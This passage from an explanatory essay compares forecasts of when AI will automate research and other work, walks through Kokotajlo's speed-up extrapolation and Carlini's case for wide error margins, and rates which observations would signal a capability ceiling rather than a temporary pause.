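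The milestones are too similar to explain the gap between the forecasts. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could happen about 20 years before the panel's milestone. The panel's milestone is more demanding in one respect, because it covers every occupation and a single one where AI lags would be enough to delay it.

Part of the difference arises because the panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI refuted several hypotheses in computer science and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding alone greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. In August, its most optimistic member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's researchers before 2029. In November, all the forecasters involved expected it in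 2027.

They also disagree about which trend to extend. The AI Futures Project's August update includes a simple model in which AI's usefulness to programmers grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that this multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AI could program without humans once the multiplier reached 20. The multiplier minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

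The answer depends heavily on how useful AI is now:

| Current speed-up | Time until a 20-fold speed-up | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (geometric mean from Anthropic's staff survey) | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |
| 2-fold (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04-fold (low end of a METR study) | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to join its study. Even so, uncertainty about the present changes the date by only two and a half years. Forecasts can differ by 20 years only if forecasters disagree about whether the trend will continue at all.

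Such a disagreement can arise from a small difference in the growth equation's return to research, which changed the time needed for 43 doublings from six years to 375 in the earlier example. People who accept the same measurements can therefore forecast 2027 if they expect AI research to speed itself up, or 2050 if they expect shortages of chips, data or demand to slow it down. Such shortages have more chances to slow progress across a wide range of jobs than in AI research alone.

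Forecasts can also be unreliable when different methods agree. In August the AI Futures Project forecast the automation of programming using three methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became more confident. But the methods shared much of the same underlying model. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves, and acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased them. New evidence made the forecast out of date less than three months later.

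The newest forecasts are also sensitive to a few months of data. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The date is less important than that condition, because METR observed a faster pace but could not yet tell whether it would keep rising.

### Carlini's case for wide error margins

In March 2025, Carlini wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or if progress soon slowed and models became only somewhat better and much cheaper. He expected something in between, but argued that people should take both extremes seriously. He was about to join Anthropic, but said he had no inside information.

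Carlini argues against confidently predicting a plateau because nobody knows of a law that sets a fundamental limit on language models. By contrast, known laws of physics explain why neither a taller tower nor a hot-air balloon can reach the Moon, even though both bring people closer to it. Without a comparable law for language models, people name something they think the models can't do, then name something else when the models do it. Carlini himself once thought that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific thing that AI won't be able to do, and to admit the mistake if AI does it.

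Carlini argued against confident extrapolation because almost every technology meets unforeseen problems when people scale it up by many orders of magnitude. Nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, and computers kept improving only because engineers replaced the tubes with transistors. Today's AI methods might have a similar replacement, but nobody can be sure of finding it in time. Carlini still expected something fundamental to stop exponential growth eventually, though he admitted that he had no idea what it would be and no direct evidence for it.

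He also said he would become much more sceptical of the optimistic future if nobody had shown within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. Developers now do this routinely, so that reason for doubt has gone. The other future he described, a plateau, is still possible because he allowed for a further year or two of growth before it.

Under exponential growth, even modest uncertainty about the doubling time matters. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours now. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 1,400 hours in three years, or eight months of full-time work. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. Genewein and colleagues warn that a mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions in such conditions. A company or government would do better to check whether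 its plans could cope with either outcome.

### Signs that would separate a ceiling from a pause

A sign is strong evidence of a ceiling if it would be much more likely near a ceiling than during a temporary pause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is close to a ceiling. A sign that is ten times as likely near a ceiling as otherwise raises this to 71%. A sign that is only 1.2 times as likely raises it to 23%. The ratings below are judgements about that ratio:

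| Observation | Other possible causes | Strength as evidence of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that no program can do better | None, if the proof is correct | Conclusive, but only for the task it covers |
| Systems built in very different ways stop at the same level | Shared training data or graders | Strong |
| Ability stays flat at several companies while effective compute grows a hundredfold, on tests with room left | A weakness in a method they all use | Strong for that method, moderate for AI in general |
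| A thousand attempts solve hardly more problems than ten | One missing idea or tool | Moderate for that model, weak for its successors |
| Reinforcement learning levels off in one training run | A software fault, short outputs or a small model | Weak |
| One new model disappoints | Measurement error, or a decision to build a cheaper model | Weak |
| Scores stop rising near the maximum of a test | Faulty tasks, or no hard tasks left | Almost none |
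| Developers spend less or release fewer models | Investors, regulation, or shortages of chips and electricity | Almost none |

Agreement between very different systems rules out many accidental causes for a lack of progress. If language models, specialised search programs and human experts all arrived at the same running time for a sorting routine, and none could improve it for years, the routine would probably be close to the best possible. Without a proof, some doubt would remain, because people failed for decades to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM, and the cause turned out to be the methods they had tried.

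*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* proposes watching four things to judge whether AI's self-improvement will take off: how fast AI improves compared with research spending, how much advanced research it does, how far it depends on human data, and what it costs to run. The comparison with spending is the most useful for detecting a ceiling. If spending must grow exponentially to keep progress steady, progress will slow when spending stops growing, whether or not AI's ability has a limit.

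On that measure, the evidence from Anthropic currently points away from a nearby ceiling, because METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up there. Davidson thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress later. If it did, giving the same researchers more chips would restore the pace, but not at a true ceiling.

Several signs of a slowdown take time to appear. At the current pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If each estimate has an independent 95% margin of error of a factor of two, the measured growth between two models released a year apart could be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. A complete stop would be obvious after a year. If the pace halved, horizons would grow 3.2-fold instead of tenfold, and the difference would be only just detectable. Researchers would still have to find out whether it came from the models' abilities, funding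 or the test itself.
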